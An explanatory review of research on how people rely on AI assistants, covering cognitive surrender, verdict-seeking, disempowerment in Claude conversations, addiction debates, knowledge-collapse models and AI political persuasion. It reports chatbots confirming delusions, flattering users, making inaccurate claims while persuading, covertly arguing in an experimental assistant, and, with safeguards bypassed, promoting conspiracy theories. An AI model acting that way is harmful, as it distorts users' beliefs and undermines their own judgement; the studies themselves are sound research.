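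Individual transcripts can be more informative than the totals. They show whether the user or the chatbot first raised an idea, whether the chatbot ever objected, and what it recommended. If a chatbot told a man to take more ketamine and he did, the chatbot contributed to the harm even if he was already becoming ill. To find out whether chatbots cause illness in people who would otherwise have stayed well, researchers would need to compare rates of new illness among similar people who use chatbots to different degrees.

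## When does reliance on an assistant become excessive?

Few people who use an assistant become deluded or cut themselves off from their families, but many more are at risk of ordinary overreliance. Researchers can measure overreliance most easily on questions with a right answer, because they can count how many of the assistant's wrong answers people accept.

### Questions with a right answer

Suppose a woman asks her assistant 100 questions about her medicines. It answers 90 correctly, and she would have got 70 right on her own. If she accepts all its answers, she gets 90 right.

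Then a news story about chatbot errors makes her wary, and she rejects 20 of the assistant's 100 answers at random. Of the 80 she keeps, 72 are right. She answers the other 20 questions herself and gets 14 right, so her total falls to 86. If she were good at spotting doubtful answers, she might reject 6 of the 10 errors and only 9 of the 90 correct answers. She would then keep 81 correct answers and get an average of 10.5 of the other 15 right herself, for a total of 91.5.

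In general, if she rejects *e* wrong answers and *r* right ones, her expected total is

90 + 0.7*e* − 0.3*r*.

She answers 70% of questions correctly on her own, so each error she rejects adds an average of 0.7 correct answers, and each correct answer she rejects loses an average of 0.3. She benefits if she rejects fewer than seven correct answers for every three errors. Equivalently, rejecting answers helps her when the assistant's accuracy on them is below her own 70%. In the last case, the assistant was right on 9 of the 15 answers she rejected, or 60%, so rejecting them helped. In the random fifth it was right on 90%, so her replacements were worse on average.

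Telling good answers from bad therefore matters more than general distrust. But her skill gained her only 1.5 answers, and she would have less to gain with a better assistant. If the assistant got 98 of the 100 right, catching both errors would not make up for rejecting five correct answers.

The calculation assumes that she is equally accurate on every question, including those the assistant gets wrong, but some questions are hard for everyone. If she would get only 40% of the assistant's errors right on her own, her careful rejections would leave her with 89.7, slightly worse than accepting everything. She would do better to look up the answers she doubts or ask a pharmacist. The total also gives every mistake the same weight, but catching one dangerous combination of drugs may justify checking dozens of answers that turn out to be correct.

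In experiments, people catch few of an assistant's errors. Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call adopting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender". They gave people reasoning problems and access to an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Across 1,372 participants, its faulty reasoning was accepted 73.2% of the time and overruled 19.7% of the time, according to Orland's *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*. Gizmodo's *Cognitive surrender is a new and useful term* reports that people who used AI were 11.7% more confident than those who didn't. Surrender was more common among people who trusted AI more and among those who scored lower on fluid intelligence or enjoyment of hard thinking.

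According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), Shaw and Nave regard AI as a third system of thought, alongside intuition and deliberation. Their findings don't depend on that theory. Accepting a wrong answer is not always foolish, since someone who has found chatbots right nine times in ten has some reason to accept the next answer.

Incentives and feedback can help people reject bad AI advice. In the third experiment, with 450 participants, half could earn a 20-cent bonus and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42% of the faulty advice, compared with 20% for the others, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Shaw and Nave found that the incentives also raised scores when the AI was accurate, so participants probably did not just distrust everything, which would have led them to reject more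 correct answers too. Outside a laboratory, people rarely get such feedback, and someone who takes bad advice about a pension may not find out for twenty years.

### Asking for a verdict, or for help in reaching one

A person may have good reason to decide alone whether to leave a partner or forgive a brother, because such questions have no standard correct answer. The answer depends on what the person values, and they will have to live with the decision.

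Myra Cheng, who led the study of sycophancy that used Reddit posts, has since studied how people put such questions to assistants. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, separate requests for a judgement, which they call "oracle" use, from requests for help in judging. They do this for four kinds of task, with examples like these:

| Task | Asking for a judgement | Asking for help in judging |
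|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Does this text mean she is upset? | What are a few ways to read this text? |
| Judging right and wrong | Was my manager unfair to criticise me? | What would make the criticism fair or unfair? |
| Choosing what to do | Plan my evening for me. | What could I do this evening? |
| Expressing oneself | Write and tell her I can't come. | Make my draft warmer but still firm. |

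An assistant's reply is specific and confident, so it leaves the user less to work out than a coin toss or an oracle does. People who toss a coin over a decision often discover from their disappointment at the result what they wanted, and visitors to Delphi had to interpret the oracle's answers. Cheng and colleagues worry that people who rely on assistants' replies will lose practice in making up their minds, but they did not measure whether this happens.

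To measure how often people ask, the researchers had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sort about 68,000 prompts from two public collections. Most came from WildChat, which contains ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. The rest came from ThoughtTrace, a smaller collection from 2026. Two human annotators each agreed with the model on nearly three-quarters of a test sample, which is reasonable for a choice among nine categories.

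More than 90% of requests asked for a verdict when people wanted to understand someone or judge right and wrong, compared with only about half when they were choosing what to do or writing to someone. The 90% figure is less alarming than it sounds because it partly reflects how people talk. People are far more likely to ask a friend "Was I unreasonable?" than to ask for a list of relevant considerations. The wording of a request is also a poor guide to how the user will respond to the reply. A man who types "Should I take the job?" may read the reply, disagree with it and feel surer of his own view.

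Cheng and colleagues followed individuals over time by asking people to upload their entire ChatGPT or Claude histories to an analysis tool. Fifty-two Americans contributed 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. The odds that a given user sought a verdict when asking a personal question rose by about 40% a year. Someone who began by seeking verdicts in half of their personal questions would do so in 58% of them after one year and 73% after three.

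The trend is weaker by other measures. Verdict requests did not grow significantly as a share of all messages, partly because people less often asked the assistant to write personal messages for them. In WildChat, the share of personal questions that asked for a verdict did not rise either, although requests to interpret people and situations did. The clearest change is in volume. The donors sent about twice as many messages each year, and their requests for verdicts grew slightly faster. It is less certain that people in general are also changing how they ask, because these 52 donors volunteered to share their histories and already used assistants for personal matters.

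The donors misjudged their own habits. Before seeing the analysis, they ranked the eight uses in the table by frequency, and only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent use. When asking for a particular kind of verdict was among a donor's three most common uses, the donor ranked it near the bottom or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for requests for help in judging. Some of the mismatch may come from donors understanding the categories differently from the software, but 51 of the 52 accepted the analysis as accurate after seeing it.

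Many disliked what they saw. One person felt "a little gross" about it, and another explained, "I doubt myself a LOT." Nineteen said they intended to ask for fewer verdicts, but nobody checked whether they did. Asked about their overall use of AI, however, 25 thought it was about right, 23 thought it was too much and 4 wanted to use it more.

The assistant's behaviour may encourage people to ask for verdicts. Cheng and colleagues reanalysed a three-week trial in which 1,015 people talked to a sycophantic, challenging or balanced chatbot. Requests for verdicts made up 5.4% of messages to the sycophantic chatbot, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the balanced one. Flattery cannot fully explain the difference, because the share was about as high for the challenging chatbot as for the sycophantic one. Perhaps people ask for more opinions from any chatbot that states them firmly.

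In another experiment, 520 people discussed a decision they were facing with a partner labelled as either AI or human. Requests for a verdict made up 20.0% of messages to the "AI" and 11.1% of those to the "human". Both partners were language models, but the researchers had told the "human" one to act like a person, so the difference may come from its replies as well as its label.

Cheng and colleagues tested two ways to make models less likely to give verdicts. The simpler one tells the model in the prompt that the user wants to work the matter out alone. The other is further preference training on pairs of responses in which the preferred one leaves the judgement to the user. Both reduced verdicts by similar amounts. When the researchers had models predict what users wanted before replying, the larger commercial models predicted "a fast answer" 47% to 58% of the time.

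The models that gave the fewest verdicts also received the lowest quality scores from a reward model. When 198 people compared pairs of replies, they chose the less directive one 46% of the time. When asked which reply would better help them develop their own interpretation, they chose the less directive one 53% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. Some of these replies may have been less useful, since a person deciding tonight whether to go to a funeral may need an opinion more than another question.

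### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

Asking an assistant for a verdict is a weak sign of excessive reliance. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for stronger signs in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. When they wrote the paper, Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

By their definition, people are disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince this person that the forest is only scrubland. It might describe the forest accurately but press the view that economic needs come first. Or the person might know the facts and care about the forest,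 but submit a public comment drafted by the assistant that doesn't express that concern.

Transcripts rarely show what someone values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for these three things to happen. A conversation has "reality distortion potential" if it could lead the user to false beliefs. It has "value judgment distortion potential" if the user is handing moral judgements to the assistant, and "action distortion potential" if the user is handing over decisions or actions in which values matter. This potential can exist without harm, as it usually does when patients rely on a doctor.

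Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each relevant conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. That standard is lenient on a four-level scale, because a "severe" rating would meet it even if the human had chosen "moderate".

Severe reality distortion potential was the most common of the three at that level, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. A conversation qualified if, for example, Claude confirmed a delusional belief or supplied fabricated information. Sharma and colleagues point out that at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these daily. About one conversation in 300 came from a user who seemed severely vulnerable, such as someone in an acute crisis. At the same volume, that would be roughly 300,000 conversations a day.

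These daily totals are based on the assumption that other assistants have the same rates as Claude, which may not be true. About 40% of the Claude conversations were about software development, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential of any kind. The rate was about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% each for health and wellness and for society and culture. An assistant that people use less for programming and more for personal advice could therefore have a higher overall rate, even if it behaved exactly as Claude does.

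The severe cases resemble the spirals that researchers have simulated. Usually the user brought a suspicion, Claude endorsed it with words such as "CONFIRMED", and the user built on the endorsement. Some users came to see technical glitches and coincidences as proof that relatives or intelligence services were watching them. Claude also made moral judgments, calling partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only one side. In some conversations about dating, it wrote every message for the user, including the emojis, and told the user to wait three or four hours before sending.

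A small number of conversations contained signs that harm had occurred. Users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations and to have acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some people who had sent messages drafted by Claude later said "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. Most people who had adopted distorted beliefs expressed no regret.

These rates are probably too low, because the researchers saw each conversation in isolation. A woman who ends a friendship on Claude's advice and regrets it a month later has no reason to tell Claude. The ratings for potential could be too low or too high. The first screening step missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations, but the classifier for users who treat Claude as an authority also mistakenly flagged people who had told Claude to call them "Master". The ratings may also count someone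 who asks for the exact wording of a difficult email, is happy with the result, and acts on their own values by sending it.

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For each of the three kinds, the share of thumbs up was above average in conversations with moderate or severe potential. It was also above average where users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. The share was below average only where there were signs that users had handed over a judgement or an action against their own values, and those signs often included regret. People evidently notice when a message they sent did not sound like them, but they cannot tell from how a belief feels that it is false.

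Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings favoured disempowering replies, and preference training can make a model produce more of what users approve of, as happened with sycophancy. In a further test, though, a reward model of the kind used to train Claude did not favour such replies. The researchers took 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and had the reward model choose among them. Its choices were disempowering about as often as replies picked at random, so it did not discourage such replies either.

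In the rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, even within the riskiest subjects. The increase may reflect changes in Claude, in its users or in who leaves a rating. For instance, as models make fewer obvious mistakes, fewer people will rate a conversation because the code didn't run, and personal conversations will make up a larger share of those rated.

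### Two weeks without an assistant

Transcripts also can't show what people would have done without an assistant. Zhao, Wang and colleagues tested this in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) by paying people to stop using assistants. Between May and July 2026, they randomly assigned 625 Americans who had been using ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 addresses of AI services, and the researchers checked ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the conversations they shared were about relationships or personal reflection.

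Those who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely relative to the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile for loneliness. They also met more people face to face (0.18 standard deviations) and felt better supported. Their emotional state, general well-being and working hours did not change significantly, although the study did not measure how much work they got done.

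Some participants described asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas when they would normally have asked ChatGPT. If this explains the result, an assistant can harm users' social lives even when all its answers are correct, because it replaces conversations with other people. However, only 7.7% of the answers to an open question mentioned turning to people for this sort of help, and 42.3% reported little or no change in social life.

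Zhao and colleagues also found that people with older ChatGPT accounts benefited more from stopping, but people who used it for more hours a day did not. This counts against the simplest explanation, that time with an assistant replaces time with people, because the heaviest daily users should then have benefited most. The researchers suggest that an assistant becomes part of people's routines over the years, so stopping changes more of what they do.

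The effect on loneliness is small and uncertain. Participants knew which group they were in and may have expected a break from AI to do them good. The two-week group could earn an $80 bonus for complying, while the one-day group could earn $5.71. This probably explains why 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, but only 74% of the one-day group did. If lonelier people in the two-week group dropped out, the benefit would look larger than it was. Statistical corrections for dropouts gave similar results, but they can only use what people had already reported. However, about a fifth of those in the two-week group who finished did not fully give up AI, which would make the measured effect too small.

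Two weeks after the experiment, 442 people answered another survey. The two-week group was still less lonely than the one-day group, now by 0.16 standard deviations, and felt more competent and more in control of their lives. They also reported using AI less, but the usage records that 326 people shared showed no significant difference. They may have kept the habit of asking other people for help, or they may have come to see themselves as people who use AI less and answered accordingly.

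Even with these doubts, random assignment makes this better evidence about cause than surveys of heavy users. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), for example, links lasting companionship with chatbots to less contact with people and, through that, to lower well-being. It followed users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, for about a year, but only 439 of the original 1,182 answered the second survey. Nobody assigned them to use chatbots, so some may have turned to Character.AI because they had already lost touch with friends.

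### Is it addiction?

People who stop doing something they are addicted to usually feel worse at first. On average, Zhao and colleagues' participants did not feel worse when they stopped using AI, which suggests that ordinary daily use of an assistant is not an addiction. But everyone in the experiment had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, so the experiment probably left out the people who would have found stopping hardest.

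Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, object to the idea of "ChatGPT addiction". They found at least four questionnaires for measuring it, all modelled on the criteria for substance use disorders. They argue that calling a behaviour addictive requires convincing evidence of impaired control, distress, harmful consequences and trouble functioning in daily life, and that studies of chatbots had not provided it. They compare the worry to earlier panics about new technologies and warn that the label could lead to unnecessary treatment.

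In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments from people who say they are addicted to chatbots. They found many of the standard signs of addiction, such as conflict with the rest of life and relapse after attempts to stop. They think chatbots attract people because, like a genie, they give people exactly what they want for almost no effort. They distinguish people absorbed in role play, people attached to an artificial companion, and people in "epistemic rabbit holes", who can't stop asking questions. The last group is the most relevant to general-purpose assistants.

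The posts are good evidence that some people feel unable to stop and suffer as a result. They can't show how many, because Shen and colleagues searched for words such as "addiction" and "hooked" and so mostly found people who already described themselves that way. The posts also end in April 2025. Sharma and colleagues' transcripts contain similar cases, including people who asked Claude whether to shower or eat first.

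Some surveys produce very high estimates of how common the problem is. Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, cites a study of Chinese adolescents in which 17% were "dependent" on AI at first and 24% a semester later. In a survey of 248 students in Zimbabwe, 33% showed addictive patterns. Neither of the main psychiatric manuals lists such a disorder. Vasiliu attributes the variation between studies largely to their different questionnaires, populations and criteria.

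The questionnaires are the weakest part of research on problematic AI use. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviews 37 studies and compares what researchers said they were measuring with the questions they used. Many had taken questions about smartphones, social media or computers and replaced the name of the technology. One study borrowed seven questions from a scale for fast-food addiction. Some questions were only about preference, such as whether people always prefer to use ChatGPT to find information. A student might agree because they rely on ChatGPT too much, or because they find it quicker.

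Dagnino and colleagues suspect that much of what researchers call AI dependence is "adaptive delegation", like relying on a calculator or a search engine. They propose that use becomes a problem when it causes loss of control, distress or real difficulty in daily life. More than half of the 37 studies surveyed university students, and nearly all used questionnaires given only once. The studies regularly find that people with higher scores are more depressed or lonely, but they cannot show which came first.

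Vasiliu describes a case that clearly meets the stricter test. A 50-year-old man with a history of depression had ChatGPT play five virtual lovers, all based on an idol he admired, and spent about two hours a day with them. He slept badly and his work suffered. With his psychiatrist's agreement, he replaced the five with two characters who resembled caring sisters, and ruled out love as a subject. He improved gradually over the next ten days while still using ChatGPT, so his trouble seems to have come from what he used it for. One patient's recovery can't establish that, since he might have improved anyway.

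A definition of excessive reliance that requires distress or loss of control would avoid treating satisfied users as patients, but it would miss some of the most serious cases. In Sharma and colleagues' study, most people who had adopted false beliefs expressed no regret, and conversations like theirs received more approval than average. A man who wrongly believes that his family is spying on him, and is grateful to the assistant for agreeing, might report on a questionnaire that he can stop using the assistant whenever he likes.

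## What happens when many people rely on the same few assistants?

A programmer who asks an assistant about a strange bug gets her answer in private. If she had asked on a public forum such as Stack Overflow, other programmers could have read the reply for years, and AI companies could have trained models on it. One private question hardly matters, but more than a billion people now use a handful of assistants, and together their choices change what everyone can know.

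### How good advice could shrink shared knowledge

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models mathematically how an assistant could help each user and still leave society knowing less. In the model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, which is the same for everyone (such as how a disease works), and specific knowledge about one person's situation (such as her symptoms). The model assumes that specific knowledge is useless without general knowledge, just as a doctor who has noted every symptom still can't treat a disease that nobody understands.

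People learn in order to deal with their own situations, and in doing so each adds a little to the general knowledge that the next generation inherits. An engineer who tracks down a rare fault mainly wants her own system to work again. If she publishes the fix, most of the benefit goes to strangers, so that benefit hardly affects how much effort she makes.

The assistant in the model gives advice about specific situations and adds nothing to general knowledge. As its advice improves, people have less reason to learn, so they contribute less. Meanwhile, general knowledge goes out of date as new diseases and treatments appear. Let X be the stock of general knowledge that a generation inherits, measured by how precise people's estimates are, and let c be what its learning adds. The next generation inherits X′, where

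1/X′ = 1/(X + c) + d,

and d reflects how fast the world changes. Suppose d is 0.05. A generation that inherits 4 units and adds 1 will pass on exactly 4. If an assistant halves what each generation adds, the stock falls until it settles at about 2.9. Even this understates the loss, because learning about one's own case is worth less when there is less general knowledge to apply to it. People then cut their effort again, and the stock falls further.

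Whether general knowledge stops falling depends on how strongly effort responds to its reward. When general knowledge is scarce, halving it reduces the reward for effort by about 30%. A quarter as much new learning is then enough to keep the smaller stock steady. If the 30% cut reduces effort to less than a quarter of its earlier level, the knowledge drains away. This happens when the elasticity of effort is above 4, so that a 10% smaller reward would cut effort by more than a third.

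If effort is less elastic than that, better advice lowers general knowledge gradually. If it is more elastic, society can reach "knowledge collapse", a state with no general knowledge. With moderately accurate advice, this happens only to societies that start with too little general knowledge, but above a certain level of accuracy it happens to all of them.

In this model, more accurate advice always lowers general knowledge. People may still gain at first, because the improvement in their own decisions outweighs that loss, but beyond some level of accuracy the loss is larger. Where general knowledge can collapse and very many people share what they learn, the best level of accuracy is more than 80% of the level that makes collapse certain. A regulator aiming for the best result would therefore have little room for error. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that regulators could withhold the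 advice completely until general knowledge recovers, then permanently cap its accuracy. Under such a cap, patients would get worse medical advice than the system could give. Better sharing of what people learn, by contrast, always helps in the model.

*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) calls the proposed remedy politically infeasible and objects that nobody has measured the elasticity on which collapse depends. It also disputes the assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge. AI already produces such knowledge where a computer can check the result, as in formal proofs. Acemoglu and colleagues examine this case and find that a steady supply of AI-made knowledge would keep general knowledge from falling to zero, although society could still get stuck at a low level.

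In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model assumes everyone in a generation is identical and generations never overlap, so it has no older people who go on teaching the young. The criticism is fair, but adding such people may not lead to the optimistic outcome. People who learn and teach regardless of reward would enter the equation in the same way as AI-made knowledge, which prevents a total collapse of knowledge but still allows a low level of it.

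### When cheap answers leave out rare knowledge

*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) presents an earlier model, in which knowledge collapses because of the content of AI answers. It assumes that language models tend to return common views and omit unusual ones. In the simulation, 25 people can pay full price to sample the whole range of knowledge or pay less for an AI sample that leaves out the edges, which make up more than 40% of that range. The latest 100 samples make up public knowledge. Every ten rounds, a new generation assumes that the range it inherits is all there is to know.

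Peterson measured how far public knowledge was from the truth on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). After nine generations, the distance was 0.09 when AI samples cost the same as full ones, 0.22 when they were 20% cheaper and 0.40 when they were half the price. The effect was minimal when the AI left out only the rarest knowledge, and smaller when people quickly noticed that rare knowledge had become more valuable.

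Improving assistants has opposite effects in the two models. More varied answers would largely solve the problem Peterson describes, but in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, people learn less for themselves as an assistant's advice becomes more useful.

Peterson also asked two small language models, both now long outdated, to list twenty languages, 100 times each. Their lists included Italian 508 times and a sign language once, although about 72 million people use sign languages and 68 million speak Italian. The comparison is a little unfair because the 72 million use many different sign languages. Still, a reader who saw only such lists might never think of signing as language.

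Assistants that search the web can narrow their own sources. In simulations, *RAG Collapse* (2026) found that a model's answers became less varied when it retrieved documents it had written itself. People can contribute to this narrowing without publishing any AI-written text. If a journalist asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and writes her own article about them, an assistant may later cite it. Software that detects AI writing would not flag her article. Journalists could already copy from Google's top results before AI, but AI makes such articles much easier to produce.

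### What is happening to the sources

Some public sources are already losing contributors. The critique of Acemoglu and colleagues' model cites a 25% decline in knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow. Acemoglu and colleagues think the evidence strongly indicates that people are turning to AI tools instead. They also cite a study that found people read and wrote less on Wikipedia about subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute.

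The number of posts Stack Overflow has lost is a poor measure of lost knowledge, because the archive loses little if the missing questions already had good answers there. The greater danger is that experienced programmers will stop publicly working through new problems, for which assistants have no earlier answers to draw on.

Volunteers may write less when fewer people read their work, but a publisher who pays writers also needs income. A hypothetical health website that earns two cents a visit and spends $10,000 a month on writers breaks even at 500,000 monthly visits. If a fifth of those readers read an AI summary instead of clicking through, the site falls $2,000 short that month, even if the summary relies on its articles. The studies of Stack Overflow and Wikipedia did not measure income. The Pew finding that people click less when they see a summary suggests that publishers are at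 risk, but it does not show how much they have lost.

### Getting one's own beliefs back

Assistants also learn from what their users say and prefer. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) argues that this could entrench false beliefs. Users tell an assistant what they think, developers train the next version on data that reflect those views, and users then take the new version's agreement as independent confirmation.

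In their mathematical model, people estimate an unknown quantity from their own imperfect observations and from an assistant that has learned from all of them. Each trip from the users to the assistant and back multiplies the weight of old opinions by

g = n × a × b,

where n is the number of users, a is the weight the assistant gives each user's belief, and b is the weight each user gives the assistant's. If g is below 1, the echoes fade and everyone approaches the truth. If it is above 1, the echoes grow until they drown out new observations. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough. At a g of 1.1, an old opinion more than doubles in weight after eight trips.

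In the model, the group then becomes certain of a false value, though "false" here only means not exactly right. The group settles on a weighted average of what people observed early on. If many people made those observations independently, the average could be very close to the truth. The danger is much greater when early users make the same mistake. Real users also talk to each other and check facts, and assistants have sources other than their users' opinions.

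Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which GPT-4.1 Nano played 100 people and an authority they consulted. The simulated people started with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum on four subjects, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The authority read everyone's opinion and announced a combined view, and each person then updated their own. After 200 rounds of this, opinions on each subject had gathered near one extreme. But the same model played every part, and the researchers told it how much to trust the authority, so the result may reflect how GPT-4.1 Nano behaves more than how people do.

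The researchers looked for evidence from real users in WildChat's conversations from 2023 and 2024. They extracted the ideas in users' messages and measured the variety of those about morality, politics or religion. Over the year, variety fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend in variety turned downwards at each of the three dates when the site switched to a new version of a model. When the researchers followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures fell after new versions arrived, but only two of the falls were statistically significant.

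The changes at the switching dates are the best evidence for the hypothesis, but they are weak evidence. A new version might be better at certain tasks and so attract different questions. People can also write about a narrower range of ideas without changing their beliefs. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why variety dropped, and nobody has shown that the new versions had absorbed these users' opinions.

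Having many assistants might reduce the risk. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) model systems that learn from people's beliefs and feed those beliefs back to them. Systems trained on local or topic-specific data always improved learning in their model. Replacing them with a single global system made people worse at learning about at least one aspect of the world. They also found that if a system updates too quickly, no way of weighting its training data reliably improves learning.

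### How far a conversation can move people

Feedback loops can form without anyone planning them, but whoever controls an assistant can also deliberately push its users in a chosen direction. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa during conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites the episode as a crude example of what a company could do more subtly.

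Chatbots can persuade people who agree to talk about politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Conversations with a model trying to persuade them lasted nine minutes on average and, relative to a control group, moved people's agreement by about 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a written message from it. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

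Models that received people's initial opinions, and in some cases their age, gender and politics, were only 0.43 points more persuasive than models that did not. An assistant with years of someone's conversations would have far more information about them, but the experiments did not test that.

Packing the conversation with claims that sounded like evidence increased persuasion the most, but it also made the models less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points. In those conditions, models made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16% across all conditions. A person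 talking to one of the most persuasive models would therefore hear between six and seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in a typical conversation.

The false claims may not have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. A developer might therefore be able to build a model that is both persuasive and accurate, but a developer who rewards only persuasion has no reason to expect accuracy.

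Changing someone's opinion is also different from getting them to act. In Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, tried to persuade British adults to sign real petitions. A conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The models mainly got signatures from people who already supported the cause, so this kind of persuasion could matter in a low-turnout election.

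### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In these experiments, researchers paid people to have a political conversation. Velez and colleagues instead tested an assistant that had to wait for an opportunity to persuade. They built their own assistant, ran it on Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V3.2, and randomly assigned 3,160 American voters to different versions. For eight weeks, one version argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group used an ordinary version and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

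The hidden arguments moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, those effects correspond to shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from no change.

The hidden version mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of its conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But rarity is not the whole explanation, because people whose habits gave the assistant more openings heard more than twice as many arguments and were no more persuaded. A passing remark in a conversation about household budgets is probably much less persuasive than a sustained debate.

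Users also rated the hidden version as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it, which gives a company a commercial reason to avoid this kind of manipulation. A determined company might still have a larger effect than the researchers did, because it could train a model to persuade instead of only instructing it to. An effect of 0.034 is tiny for one person, but Velez and colleagues point out that it could matter in a close election.

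Writing suggestions may get around the shortage of openings, because the writer has already chosen the subject. In a 2023 experiment cited by Qiu and colleagues, Jakesch and colleagues found that writing with an opinionated language model affected users' own views. People may think of such a tool as help with wording and never weigh its suggestions as arguments. An email program could offer suggestions many times a day, but the results on basic income give reason to doubt that frequent small nudges add up to a large effect.

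### The same power used to correct false beliefs

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo talked to 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory. It answered each person's own reasons with evidence, and belief fell by about 20% on average, which would take someone from 80 to about 64 on a 100-point scale. Many psychologists had thought that evidence does little to change such beliefs because they meet emotional needs. The result suggests that earlier attempts to change them may have failed partly because the evidence was too general.

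Other researchers have since repeated the approach. A review cited by Velez and colleagues found that AI conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes a harder test with 789 Americans in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, when many facts were still unknown. An assistant could hold millions of such conversations a day, far more than the few that a person doing this work full-time could manage.

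Ordinary use can help too. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports an experiment in which British participants who used a chatbot to research subjects such as immigration and climate change learned as much as those who searched the internet. AI search summaries also mostly reject conspiracy theories, although researchers at the ADM+S Centre in Australia found that the summaries often do little more than label the theories misinformation.

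These successes depend on what developers tell the model to do. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 2,724 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to argue either for or against it. With its safeguards bypassed, the model raised belief in the theory as effectively as it lowered it.

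Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes a useful test of whether persuasive AI helps people. Its *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) compares how well a system persuades people of true claims with how well it persuades them of anything at all. The altered GPT-4o was no more persuasive when arguing for true claims than for false ones. More persuasive AI would help people only if developers also made it harder to use to spread falsehoods.

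### Assistants that filter what people see

People could also use their own assistants to defend against outsiders' attempts to persuade them. Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024) predicts that personal assistants will select and filter much of the information that reaches their users. This filtering could be crucial protection, especially if AI becomes much better at persuasion than people are. An assistant could point out a misleading statistic or block a flood of messages from a political campaign.

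But the same filter could prevent people from changing their minds when they should. Forethought worries that some people will ask their assistants to protect them from views that they now find reprehensible but that may be correct. A religious or political community might also press its members to use such a filter, perhaps without stating its real purpose. People whose beliefs become less accurate might then be worse at recognising that they need a better assistant.

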